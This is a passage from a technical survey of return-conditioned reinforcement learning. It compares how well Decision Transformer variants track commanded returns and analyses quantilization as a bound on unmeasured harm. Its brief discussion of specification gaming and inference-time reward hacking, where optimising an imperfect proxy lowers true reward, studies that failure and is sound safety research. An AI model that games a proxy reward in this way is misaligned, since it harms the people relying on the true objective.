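An opponent is a source of luck and may play differently after training, which would make ESPER's averages wrong. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* proves that in deterministic games, the policy is sure to achieve its target if the new opponent plays as the recorded opponents did in episodes that reached that target. When the target is high, those opponents usually blundered, so the new one has to blunder too.

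The method (ARDT) labels each move with its worst-case return, assuming that the agent plays its best afterwards. It estimates the opponent's minimum and the agent's maximum by expectile regression. If an opponent chooses the payoffs in the gambling example, the three actions have worst cases of −15, −6 and 1, so a policy given a high command chooses the safe action.

The scores below are averages in Connect Four, from −1 (always losing) to 1 (always winning), after training on a mixture of nearly random and nearly perfect play.

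| Opponent's share of optimal moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | ARDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −0.98 | −1 |

ARDT's advantage is clearest against the 70% opponent, and none of the methods does well against an opponent that plays perfectly. On nine robot datasets with an adversary disturbing the controls, ARDT had the best worst-case return on five, ESPER on three and the Decision Transformer on one.

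#### Games that also involve chance

ARDT's definition averages over random transitions, but its training loss takes a maximum over recorded pairs of next state and next move. The loss therefore treats a lucky transition as something the agent could have chosen, which is the same mistake as in *ACT*'s value function.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, from 2025, illustrates the damage with a two-stage game. Two of the agent's three opening moves pay 8 whatever happens. After the third, one reply by the opponent leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the agent can get at most 5, and otherwise to a state where it can get 15. The opponent's other reply always leads to the state with 15. The risky move is therefore worth

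$$\min(0.9\times5+0.1\times15,\ 15)=6$$

against the best opponent. If luck counts as a choice, both replies appear to allow 15, and ARDT prefers the risky move to a certain 8.

The paper's own method, CART, learns three functions in the right order. The first averages over the random transition, the second takes the minimum over the opponent's replies, and the third takes the maximum over the agent's moves. The resulting value becomes the training label. Trained on 100,000 episodes of random play per game, CART had the highest average worst-case return across five small artificial games. It is not yet known whether it works in large games with patchy data.

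With either method, a moderate command sets a floor. In this game, a command of 6 would select the risky move, which averages 6 against the best opponent but returns 15 if the opponent chooses the wrong reply. A worst-case label therefore doesn't protect a user who is worried about overshooting.

### The methods compared

The last column says whether a user can ask for a moderate level. "On average" means that single episodes may still miss.

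| Method | What it conditions on | What it must learn | What it guarantees | Can it command a moderate level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | average return of a cluster | clusters free of luck, and their averages | the correct average, if no luck leaks in | yes, on average |
| Dichotomy of Control | a latent with a predicted average return | an encoder, a leak detector, a prior and a value for each latent | the predicted average, if no luck leaks in and the fit is perfect | yes, on average, though the published version takes the highest |
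| Q-learning Decision Transformer | the larger of recorded return and estimated value | a conservative value function | the best action, if every label is the true optimal value | poorly, because it raises low labels |
| *ACT* | advantage of each action | action values, state values and the largest advantage in each state | improvement on the reference policy, if the advantages are exact | in principle, though the published version commands the largest |
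| Critic-Guided Decision Transformer | recorded return, with a critic's correction | the mean and spread of returns for each action | no proven bound on the miss | yes, if some action averages the target |
| *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) | recorded return, with estimated value rising alongside it | action values | a smaller error from limited data, with no protection from luck | yes, where chance plays little part |
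| SPLT Transformer | nothing the user sets | separate models of agent and world | no proven bound | no, it takes the best worst case |
| ARDT | worst-case return | minimax values | the target, if the opponent plays as in the matching data and transitions are deterministic | only as a floor |
| CART (2025) | worst-case average return | values averaged over chance, then minimised and maximised | a robust policy, if the values are exact | only as a floor, on average |

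## How closely trained models follow their targets

Luck explains many misses in random environments, but trained policies also miss their targets in tasks that involve almost no chance. The first tests of the Decision Transformer seemed to show good return tracking, but later tests on the same kinds of simulated robots found large errors. The results differ partly because the tests covered different ranges of targets. Researchers have proposed three causes for the errors: the network may give the command too little weight, the data may contain too few episodes at some returns, and nothing in training forces a higher command to produce better behaviour.

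### The 2021 curves

Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on Atari games and simulated robots, varied the target return over a wide range, and plotted the average return for each target. Target and average return were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly in Pong and for two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In Seaquest, the policy could follow targets above the highest return in its data, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the method can sometimes extrapolate.

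These results came from favourable conditions. The robot data were "medium-replay" recordings, which contain everything an agent did while it learned to perform moderately well, so they include many levels of skill. In Seaquest, the Decision Transformer scored only 2.5 on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a professional scores 100. Beating the best recorded return is probably much easier at that level than near the top of the scale.

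### Too little weight on the command

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* tracked return-to-go during episodes with a four-legged robot called Ant. Whatever the target, the Decision Transformer's return-to-go fell in nearly a straight line to far below zero, instead of ending near zero. The robot kept earning reward at about the same rate after reaching the target.

The paper's explanation for the problem is the attention mechanism, which updates each entry in the sequence with a weighted mix of the entries up to that point, with weights that sum to one. In the first layer of the trained model, most of the weight went to states and very little to returns-to-go, so little information about the target could reach the part of the network that chooses the action. This evidence is indirect, because an entry with a small weight can still have a strong effect, but it fits the robot's behaviour.

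The proposed repair, RADT, gives the return its own route into the network.

1. Ordinary attention runs over the states and actions only.
2. In a second attention step, each state or action entry $x$ draws on the returns-to-go up to that time and on nothing else. The network adds the resulting summary $z$ to the entry, with a learned strength $\lambda$: $x'=x+(1+\lambda)\odot z$. (The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number.)
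3. The network standardises each entry, then rescales and shifts it by amounts that it computes from the return-to-go $R$ at the same time step: $x''=(1+\gamma(R))\odot\operatorname{norm}(x')+\beta(R)$.

Step 3 resembles the remedy that Srivastava and colleagues had found in 2019, when they let the command multiply the network's internal signals.

To test the repair, the researchers chose seven evenly spaced targets for each dataset, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recorded returns. They measured the absolute tracking error on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. "Medium" data come from one half-trained policy, and "medium-expert" data add an equal amount from an expert. StARformer and Decision ConvFormer are other variants of the transformer design. Each robot row below shows the mean of the published errors for four robots.

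| Data | Decision Transformer | StARformer | Decision ConvFormer | RADT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, medium-replay | 12.7 | 15.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| Robots, medium-expert | 17.3 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 8.9 |
| Robots, medium | 28.5 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 |
| Breakout, Pong and Seaquest | 28.2 | 36.9 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 176.5 | 192.7 | 40.7 |

A policy that ignored the command and always achieved a return of 50 would have an error of 28.6 on this test. The Decision Transformer did no better than that on medium data or on the first three Atari games, but it did much better on medium-replay data, the kind Chen and colleagues used for their robot curves.

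RADT had the lowest average error on all 16 tasks, but it didn't solve the problem everywhere. On HalfCheetah's medium data its error was 36.3, about the same as the Decision Transformer's 36.9. The recorded returns there cluster in a narrow band, so most of the seven targets have few examples. (The paper's introduction gives overall error reductions of 54.9% for the robots and 34.4% for Atari, while its appendix gives 44.6% and 65.5%. The detailed results support the appendix, and the first pair looks like the share of the error that remained.)

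Removing one step at a time showed that step 3 accounted for most of the effect for the robots, while step 2 mattered more in Atari, where rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them.

Two other papers make the return input smaller. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the latest return-to-go. Older ones usually add nothing, because the difference between two successive returns-to-go is a reward the agent has already received. The latest return-to-go rescales and shifts the network's signals just before the action output. On medium data for the one-legged robot Hopper, this raised the score from 68.3 to 99.4. Hiding the older returns-to-go from an ordinary Decision Transformer gave 69.1, so the gain came mainly from the way the return-to-go enters the network. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues,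 2026) merges the return into the state before the transformer reads it, which shortens the sequence by a third. Both papers measure how high the policies score, but not how closely they follow a range of targets.

### Too little data at some returns

Improving how the command is fed to the model can't help if the data contain few examples of how to earn the commanded return. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with Doctor, a method that checks each action before taking it. In part of the training, a transformer learns to fill in randomly hidden pieces of recorded episodes. The transformer also learns a critic, $Q(h,a)$, which estimates the return that follows action $a$ after history $h$. At run time, Doctor repeats four steps.

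1. It draws $N$ numbers at random from a small interval around the current target $g$.
2. It generates one candidate action for each number, as if that number were the command.
3. The critic estimates the value of each candidate, and the program takes the action whose estimate is closest to $g$.
4. The program subtracts the reward from the target and starts again.

Let $\rho$ be the distance between the target and the nearest true value among the candidates, and let $\epsilon$ be the critic's largest error on any candidate. The chosen action's true value then misses the target by at most

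$$\rho+2\epsilon.$$

Suppose the target is 50, the candidates' true values are 43, 52 and 60, and the critic's estimates can be off by up to 3. If the critic rates the first candidate at 46 and the second at 55, it picks the first and misses the target by 7, which is within the bound of $\rho + 2\epsilon = 2 + 6 = 8$. Adding candidates can reduce $\rho$, the distance from the target to the nearest candidate, but not $\epsilon$, the critic's maximum error. The bound applies to a single decision, so errors may still add up over an episode.

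Pei and colleagues tested Doctor on medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker with the best episodes removed. Its average returns stayed closer to the targets than those of the Decision Transformer or of a model trained only to fill in hidden pieces. They showed this comparison as curves and gave error figures only for Doctor and versions of it with a part removed. On medium data, removing the critic's check raised the absolute error from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 for Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker. The results varied a lot over three training runs, so the difference for Hopper may be noise.

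The check has a weakness when the target is moderate. The analysis defines an action's value as the best return the agent can still get after taking it. Suppose the user wants 50 and every sensible action still allows 90. The rule then favours the action that most reduces the return the robot can still get, because its value is closest to 50. A robot could meet the command by stumbling when it could have walked slowly. The trained critic gives lower values than the idealised one, so it is hard to say how often this happens. A critic that estimated the return the policy would get under the remaining command would avoid the problem.

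The critic's training also gives more weight to outcomes that are better than it predicted than to those that are worse, so in a random environment it would overvalue risky actions, as *ACT*'s value function does.

A maze example from the same paper suggests that low targets are difficult too. In single runs with targets of 10, 40 and 80, the returns were 37.8, 46.9 and 80.2. The lowest target may have been impossible to meet, since every step in this maze earns some reward.

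### Making higher commands produce better actions

Imitation never compares the actions a policy would take in the same state under two different commands. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* adds that comparison in a method called Q-ALIGN DT.

1. The policy predicts an action $a$ for a recorded sequence, as usual.
2. The trainer adds a random amount $\delta$, positive or negative, to every return-to-go in the sequence, and the policy predicts another action $a^\delta$.
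3. A critic estimates the value of both actions. If $\delta$ was positive but the value fell, or the reverse, the policy pays a penalty of $|Q(s,a^\delta)-Q(s,a)|$. If the order is right, it pays nothing.
4. The trainer adds this penalty to the ordinary imitation loss.
5. The critic keeps learning alongside the policy. Its training targets use the actions that the policy would take with the return-to-go raised by a fixed amount, so that it also learns about better behaviour than the average in the data.

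The penalty enforces order but not accuracy, so the imitation loss still has to teach the policy how much reward each command means.

Step 5 was essential for low targets. When the researchers stopped updating the critic after the initial training, the tracking error roughly doubled or tripled, mostly because robots with a low target fell over within the first few steps and received almost no reward. With the full method, HalfCheetah ran slowly when given a low target.

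The test used targets 100 points of return apart, from a random policy's return to an expert's. On the usual scale, where those returns are 0 and 100, the researchers computed the root mean squared error

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big(\bar G_j-g_j\big)^2},$$

where $\bar G_j$ is the average score over 30 episodes with target $g_j$. Averaged over nine datasets, the error was 9.0 for Q-ALIGN DT, 17.9 for Decision ConvFormer, 18.6 for RADT and 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. RADT did better than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three Hopper datasets. Adding only the ordering penalty to a Decision Transformer reduced its error from 21.4 to 12.8, and a small change to the attention layers accounts for the rest of the improvement.

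QT and QCS, two methods that push the policy towards the highest-valued action, had average errors of 34.2 and 32.8, although they earn much more than the Decision Transformer when the user wants the maximum return. On Walker's medium-expert data, QT's error was 63.7, higher than the 57.7 that a policy would get by scoring 100 whatever the command. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy tracks the requested return, and a high-scoring policy can track it very poorly.

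### How much of the error comes from impossible targets

This test used the same range of targets for all of a robot's datasets. The medium data comes from a half-trained policy that earns only about a third of an expert's score, so many of the targets are far above any return in that data. A policy that matched every target up to its highest score and then leveled off would still have a large error.

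The last two columns below are calculated for HalfCheetah from each method's published best score. One assumes that the policy tracks the command perfectly up to that score, and the other assumes that it earns that score regardless of the command.

| Method and data | Best score | Measured error | Error with perfect tracking up to the best score | Error if the command has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
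| Decision Transformer, medium-replay | 36.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| Decision Transformer, medium | 42.6 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| Decision Transformer, medium-expert | 86.8 | 19.8 | 2.8 | 46.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium-replay | 57.1 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 29.7 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium | 65.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 32.7 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium-expert | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 56.7 |

Nearly all of the Decision Transformer's high error of 30.9 on medium-replay data would remain even if it tracked achievable targets perfectly. The figure is therefore consistent with the near-perfect curve from 2021 and with the error of 7.2 that the RADT paper reports for the Decision Transformer on the same data. On medium data, however, the Decision Transformer does seem to ignore the target return almost completely.

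Q-ALIGN DT tracks its target return almost perfectly up to its best score on all three datasets. However, part of its lead comes from reaching higher scores, which doesn't help someone who wants a score of 30.

### Targets beyond the data

Some policies aim for the highest return they can get when the target is too high to reach. If the target exceeds the value of every candidate action, Doctor chooses the one with the highest value. The Q-ALIGN DT paper proves that, under idealised conditions, its policy also chooses the highest-valued action as the target grows without limit.

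Other policies earn less when given higher targets. RADT's error on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data was 50.2 in the wider test, compared with 1.8 (on a different scale) in the RADT paper, which used targets inside the range of the data. Its best published score on this dataset is 41.3. A policy that kept earning 41.3 at every higher target could not have an error near 50, so RADT's return must fall sharply at high targets. The half-trained running robot described earlier also scored lower when given higher targets.

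*Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies diffusion models, which generate a design or an image by gradually removing noise, with a desired reward as the target. Raising the target pushes the output harder towards high reward, but also further from the training data, where quality may suffer. If the second effect outweighs the first, the achieved reward falls.

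An early loss can also raise a moderate return-to-go above any value in the data. Doctor or Q-ALIGN DT would then tend to maximise return, even though the user asked for a modest total.

### How users choose a target

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* notes that users generally start with a target above the highest theoretically possible return, and that performance suffers if the target is much too high or too low. This practice suits people who want the maximum return. They treat the target as a setting to tune, as with the Atari targets of about five times the best recorded return.

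Chen and colleagues trained a version of the Decision Transformer to predict returns as well as actions, in a game where the agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The predicted chance of success changed when the agent picked up the key or missed it. Someone who wants a moderate return could use such a forecast to check that the target is reasonably common in the training data from the current state. The forecast can't show whether past episodes earned that return by luck.

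The most direct approach is to try several targets and measure the results. The Q-ALIGN DT researchers used it to make HalfCheetah run at a set speed, a task the model had not been trained on. They tried 40 targets for the slowest speed and 40 for the fastest, kept the best target for each, and interpolated linearly between those two to set targets for the speeds in between. The total penalty for running at the wrong speed averaged 142 over 200 steps, compared with 765 for a Decision Transformer calibrated in the same way. With five trial targets at each end instead of 40, the penalty rose only to 159. Like the calibration of safety costs by Wachi and colleagues, this method requires trial runs in the real environment.

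### A simulated clinic

EpiCare simulates patients whose illness changes partly at random while a clinician chooses treatments. Remission earns a reward, an adverse event brings an equal penalty, and treatments and symptoms bring smaller penalties. Pei and colleagues trained policies on records from a cautious simulated clinician, then asked the policies for 40% and 80% of the highest recorded return.

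| Doctor's target | Return, compared with plain imitation | Adverse events, compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the highest recorded return | 22% higher | 52% fewer |
| 80% of the highest recorded return | 65% higher | 40% fewer |

The higher target produced about 35% more return and 25% more adverse events than the lower one. Changing the target barely affected the Decision Transformer.

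Changing Doctor's target return was useful because it let a user accept a lower return for fewer adverse events, but the policy didn't track the target accurately. Doubling the target raised the return by only about a third. If the target and the return are on the same scale, the policy must have missed at least one of the two targets by a wide margin. Two targets are also too few to show how the policy behaves between them.

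### Language models with a commanded reward

*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Several reward models each score a reply for one quality, such as helpfulness or humour. The user's command is a list of numbers $p_1,\dots,p_N$, one for each quality, that sum to one. The program places this list in front of the prompt.

Their method uses reinforcement learning and not imitation. During training, the model receives a command and writes replies, and the reward models score them. The trainer then penalises the model if the mean squared difference between its average rewards $\mathbb E[R^k]$ and the commanded numbers exceeds a tolerance. The gradient of the penalty is proportional to

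$$\sum_k\big(\mathbb E[R^k]-p_k\big)\,\nabla\,\mathbb E[R^k].$$

The penalty pushes a reward towards its commanded level from either direction, a check that ordinary return conditioning lacks. A second objective still raises the rewards, weighted by the command, so the model keeps maximising them within the tolerance.

He and colleagues report that raising a number in the command consistently raised the corresponding reward, including for commands the model had not seen in training. In a small test, an agent could fish or gather wood. A single model trained with their method divided its time roughly as commanded, while agents trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards mostly did one or the other.

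This is good evidence that a higher command raises the average reward. It is weaker evidence about single replies, because the penalty compares averages over many prompts.

### How to test return tracking

The error figures from the robot tests combine overshoots with shortfalls, and the Q-ALIGN DT figures also average returns over episodes before measuring the error. A test for users who care about overshooting needs to measure overshoots separately from shortfalls.

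1. **Use a grid of targets.** Ten or more targets should span the returns that the data cover, with a few more above and below. Reporting the two groups separately prevents impossible targets from dominating the error.
2. **Run enough episodes.** If a policy overshoots badly in one episode out of 100, then 30 episodes have only a 26% chance of including such a case. With 300 episodes the chance is 95%.
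3. **Report the spread as well as the mean.** The standard deviation and the largest overshoot at each target show what an average conceals.
4. **Report overshoot and shortfall separately.** For a target $g$ and achieved return $G$, these are
$$O=\mathbb E[\max(G-g,0)],\qquad U=\mathbb E[\max(g-G,0)].$$
Their sum is the absolute tracking error, and $O-U$ is the error of the average return. For the earlier policy that returns 0 or 100 equally often when asked for 50, both are 25.
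5. **Include a policy that ignores the command.** Plain imitation of the same data shows how large the error is when the target has no effect.
6. **Test a deterministic and a random version of the same task.** The policy should train on data from the version in which it will run. Errors in the deterministic version come from the network, the training or the data. Additional errors in the random version come from lucky training episodes and from chance that no policy could remove. Comparing the policy with the best possible one for each target, where someone can calculate it, separates those two.

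## Return conditioning compared with quantilization

A policy can hit its target return and still do harm that the return doesn't measure. A robot asked for a return of 50 may get 50 and break something on the way. Quantilization is a method of choosing actions that comes with a guarantee about unmeasured harm. It resembles return conditioning, since both start from the behaviour of a trusted agent and keep part of it. Return conditioning inherits the guarantee in a deterministic environment but can lose it entirely in a random one.

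### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the quantilizer in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer uses a base distribution $D$ over actions, a utility function that ranks them, and a fraction $q$. The base distribution might give each action the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base probability, and samples among them in proportion to their probabilities under $D$. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

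Each action above the cut-off has its probability divided by $q$, and each action below it gets zero. An action exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over, which never exceeds $D(a)/q$. So for every action

$$D_q(a)\ \le\ \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the expected harm of an action. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is. Then

$$\mathbb E_{D_q}[c]=\sum_a D_q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb E_D[c]}{q}.$$

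If the base distribution causes an accident once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on harm has higher expected utility. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. If a strategy takes some action a thousand times as often as the base does, and all the harm comes from that action, the strategy multiplies the expected harm by a thousand. A cap that holds for every possible $c$ must therefore limit this ratio for every action, and the best strategy within that limit raises the probability of the highest-ranked actions as far as it can. The argument also counts against adding an imitation bonus to the reward and maximising the sum. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent tends to settle on one action, which the base might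 almost never take.

The guarantee assumes that unmeasured effects are never good. Suppose instead that they can be worth up to $b$ per action, and that they average at least $-k$ under the base. Carey shows that the quantilizer's own average is then at least

$$-\frac kq-\Big(\frac1q-1\Big)b.$$

With $q=0.1$ and $k=b=1$, the floor falls from −10 to −19, because large benefits in the base may have offset large harms, and the selection might keep the harms and drop the benefits. If these offsetting benefits have no limit, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

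### Three ways to condition on reward

Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, distinguishes three ways of asking a Decision Transformer for a high reward.

- **A fixed reward.** The user picks a number they would be happy with, such as 100, and keeps it there. Marks compares this to a satisficer, an agent that aims for a good-enough outcome.
- **A high percentile.** The user asks for, say, the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far, and moves the target as that percentile changes. Marks calls this an implementation of a quantilizer and likes it best.
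- **Exponential weights.** The policy favours episodes in proportion to the exponential of their reward. Marks considers this much more like an optimizer and is more nervous about its safety.

A quantilizer keeps everything above the cut-off, so the matching condition is "a return of at least $g$". Asking for exactly the 95th-percentile return selects a narrower set of episodes. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal, *Scalable Soft Optimization*, explains that sampling episodes from the base distribution, given that their return reaches a threshold, is quantilization with $q$ equal to the chance of reaching it.

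Exponential weighting is the solution to a familiar problem, which is to maximise reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the base. Developers often train language models on such an objective. Let $p(\tau)$ be the base probability of an episode $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ its return and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, and define

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing out the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives, for any distribution $\pi$,

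$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The last divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the left-hand side. Marks notes that a Decision Transformer can sample from $\pi^*$ by drawing a return $R$ with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R/\lambda}$ and then conditioning on $R$. This works if the agent fully controls the episode. In a random environment, exponential weighting is optimistic about luck in the same way as control-as-inference.

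A KL penalty limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio, which is much looser than limiting every ratio. Suppose one action in a million returns 20 and all the others return 0. With $\lambda=1$, exponential weighting takes the rare action 99.8% of the time, whereas a 0.05-quantilizer takes it 20 times in a million. A policy can take a rare action often even when its divergence is small. For example, a policy that raises a one-in-a-million action to 10%, and otherwise copies the base, has a divergence of only about 1.06. A quantilizer with that divergence has $q\approx0.35$ and would take the action at most about three times in a million.

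Kolb proposes a formula that interpolates between quantilization and exponential weighting. It weights each episode by $\sigma\big((r-g)/\alpha\big)$, where $r$ is the episode's return and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the curve becomes a hard threshold at $g$ and the method becomes a quantilizer. If $g$ is far above any achievable return, only the curve's lower tail matters, and because that tail is exponential, the method becomes exponential weighting. One could implement the formula by taking an ordinary algorithm for exponential weighting and smoothly capping the return at $g$.

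Best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ candidates from the base and keeps the highest-scoring one, also caps expected harm, at $n$ times the base's, because it can't select any candidate more than $n$ times as often as the base produces it. However, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when the score is an imperfect proxy, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection increases for a broad class of methods, including best-of-$n$ and a close approximation to the KL-optimal distribution.

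### A moderate target can be a rare one

Nothing in the quantilizer's bound depends on choosing the *best* actions. Selecting any event of probability $P(E)$ raises the probability of anything else by at most the factor $1/P(E)$. For episodes that returned exactly $R$,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid R)=\frac{P(\text{harm and }R)}{P(R)}\ \le\ \frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(R)}.$$

So the return coverage $P(R)$ corresponds to $q$. The earlier behaviour policy, which makes 100 random choices between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1, gives the following factors.

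| Selected episodes | Share of all episodes | Largest possible increase in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return from 45 to 55 | 73% | 1.4 times |
| Return of 50 or more | 54% | 1.9 times |
| Return of exactly 50 | 8.0% | 13 times |
| Return of 58 or more | 6.7% | 15 times |
| Return of exactly 58 (the 95th percentile) | 2.2% | 45 times |
| Return of 70 or more | 0.0039% | 25,000 times |
| Return of exactly 30 | 0.0023% | 43,000 times |

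A return of 30 is well below average here, yet commanding it carries a larger factor than commanding 70 or more. A command is mild in the quantilizer's sense if the trusted agent often achieved the return it specifies, however high or low that return is.

These factors are worst cases. If harm is unrelated to the return, conditioning leaves it unchanged. But a competent agent's low returns are often related to harm. For example, suppose a delivery robot nearly always earns between 95 and 100. It earns 50 once in 1,000 episodes, and in half of those it lost the points by hitting something. If someone commands 50 because it sounds cautious, they get a robot that learned from those episodes and, in a deterministic environment, crashes half the time. The original robot may have crashed only once in 2,000 episodes.

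Carey, in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), similarly argues that a language model that continues human text can be seen as a quantilizer whose $q$ is the probability that a human would have written the prompt. This probability is tiny for any specific prompt, so the quantilizer's guarantee is very weak.

### From selected episodes to run time

So far the bound describes a set of selected episodes. A return-conditioned policy picks one action at a time instead of drawing a complete episode from that set, and the environment determines the states and rewards that follow.

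As before, let $V(s)$ be the behaviour policy's chance of the selected outcome from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the same chance after action $a$. The outcome can be an exact return or a threshold, provided the state includes the reward collected so far. The conditioned policy multiplies each action's probability by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$. Both policies face the same transition probabilities, so these cancel when we compare how often each policy produces a given episode:

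$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_t)}.$$

In a deterministic environment, $Q(s_t,a_t)=V(s_{t+1})$, so each numerator cancels the next denominator, as it did when the policy replayed recorded episodes. With $q=V(s_1)$, the ratio is $1/q$ for every successful episode and zero for the others. The quantilizer's bound therefore applies unchanged.

In a random environment the terms no longer cancel. For a successful episode, what remains is

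$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}=\frac1q\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q(s_t,a_t)}{V(s_{t+1})}.$$

Each factor compares the agent's prospects just before a transition with its prospects just after. Good luck makes the factor smaller than one, and bad luck makes it larger. The dangerous episodes are therefore those in which the agent reached its target despite terrible luck. They are rare among the successes because few agents recover from such luck. But the conditioned policy meets bad luck at the ordinary rate, and each time it copies the actions of the few agents that recovered.

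### A two-step example

An example constructed for this report shows how bad this can get. The agent first lands in one of two equally likely states. In the lucky state, success is certain. In the unlucky state, only a harmful action succeeds, and the behaviour policy takes it 1% of the time.

The behaviour policy succeeds with probability $q=0.5+0.5\times0.01=0.505$ and does harm with probability $0.5\times0.01=0.005$. A quantilizer with this $q$ does harm with probability at most $0.005/0.505\approx0.0099$.

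| Episode | Behaviour policy | Among its successes | Conditioned policy at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky, succeeds | 0.500 | 0.990 | 0.5 |
| Unlucky, does harm, succeeds | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| Unlucky, does no harm, fails | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

In the unlucky state, every successful episode used the harmful action, so the conditioned policy always takes it. The policy does harm in half of all episodes, about 50 times the bound. Inspecting the training examples would have revealed harm in only 1% of them.

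Making the harmful action rarer doesn't make the conditioned policy safer. If the behaviour policy took that action once in a million visits to the unlucky state, the quantilizer's bound would fall to about one in a million, but the conditioned policy would still do harm half the time. It would do harm less often if the unlucky state itself were rarer. If that state came up once in 1,000 episodes, the conditioned policy would do harm in one episode in 1,000, which is still 100 times the behaviour policy's rate.

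The same thing happens if the environment is deterministic but the episode starts in one of these two states at random. The bound then holds separately for each starting state, with the factor $1/V(s_1)$, which is 1 in the lucky state and 100 in the unlucky one. This difference, which can't be seen in the average $q$ of 0.505, is the reason to require return coverage from every starting state, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues do in their theorem.

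*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* states that exact success conditioning cannot induce dangerous distribution shift. This is true for the success rate, which the paper's chi-squared result covers and which rises from 50.5% to 100% in this example. But the claim is false for harm that the success label leaves out.

### Choosing a plan before the luck is known

Taylor's quantilizer avoids the problem because it ranks options by *expected* utility. In a task with several steps, each option is a whole policy, which specifies in advance what to do in every state. The quantilizer therefore averages over luck before it selects one.

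In the two-step example, we can treat the behaviour policy as a mixture of two plans. With probability 0.99 it draws "do no harm if unlucky", which succeeds half the time. With probability 0.01 it draws "do harm if unlucky", which always succeeds. A quantilizer with $q=0.505$ keeps all of the harmful plan's probability, since that plan ranks higher, and takes the rest from the harmless plan. It draws the harmful plan with probability $0.01/0.505\approx0.0198$ and therefore does harm with probability 0.0099, which is exactly the bound.

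The quantilizer also succeeds only 51% of the time, compared with 100% for the conditioned policy. In this task, succeeding more often requires doing more harm, which the quantilizer's guarantee limits.

Kolb identifies the same difficulty. The original formulation avoids the problem of randomness by choosing among policies, but he considers it infeasible to split that choice into separate choices of action. Conditioning at each step is feasible, but he warns that it can be risk-seeking or risk-avoiding, depending on the situation. An agent that has fallen behind its threshold needs a gamble to reach it, while one that is narrowly ahead has reason to avoid one.

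In a small enough task, the quantilizer's choice can be broken down into a choice of action in each state. The quantilizer above behaves like a policy that takes the harmful action on 1.98% of visits to the unlucky state, instead of 1%. Finding such a policy in general means limiting how much more often the agent reaches each outcome than the base does. That requires a model of the environment, and part of the appeal of return conditioning was that it didn't need one.

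#### Quantilizing every action

Applying a quantilizer separately at each step is easy but gives a poor guarantee. Each step can multiply the probability of an episode by up to $1/q$, so $T$ steps can multiply it by up to $(1/q)^T$, which is 1,024 for ten steps with $q=0.5$. Keeping the total factor down to 10 over those ten steps would require $q\approx0.79$ at every step, which leaves little selection. A commenter on Marks's post raised this concern informally, saying that actions that each look human can add up to a long-term policy that no human would follow. MIRI likewise reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

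#### What exactly gets sampled

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe a problem particular to sampling among policies. They study agents whose observed reward is false in a few "corrupt" states. Their simplest quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there.

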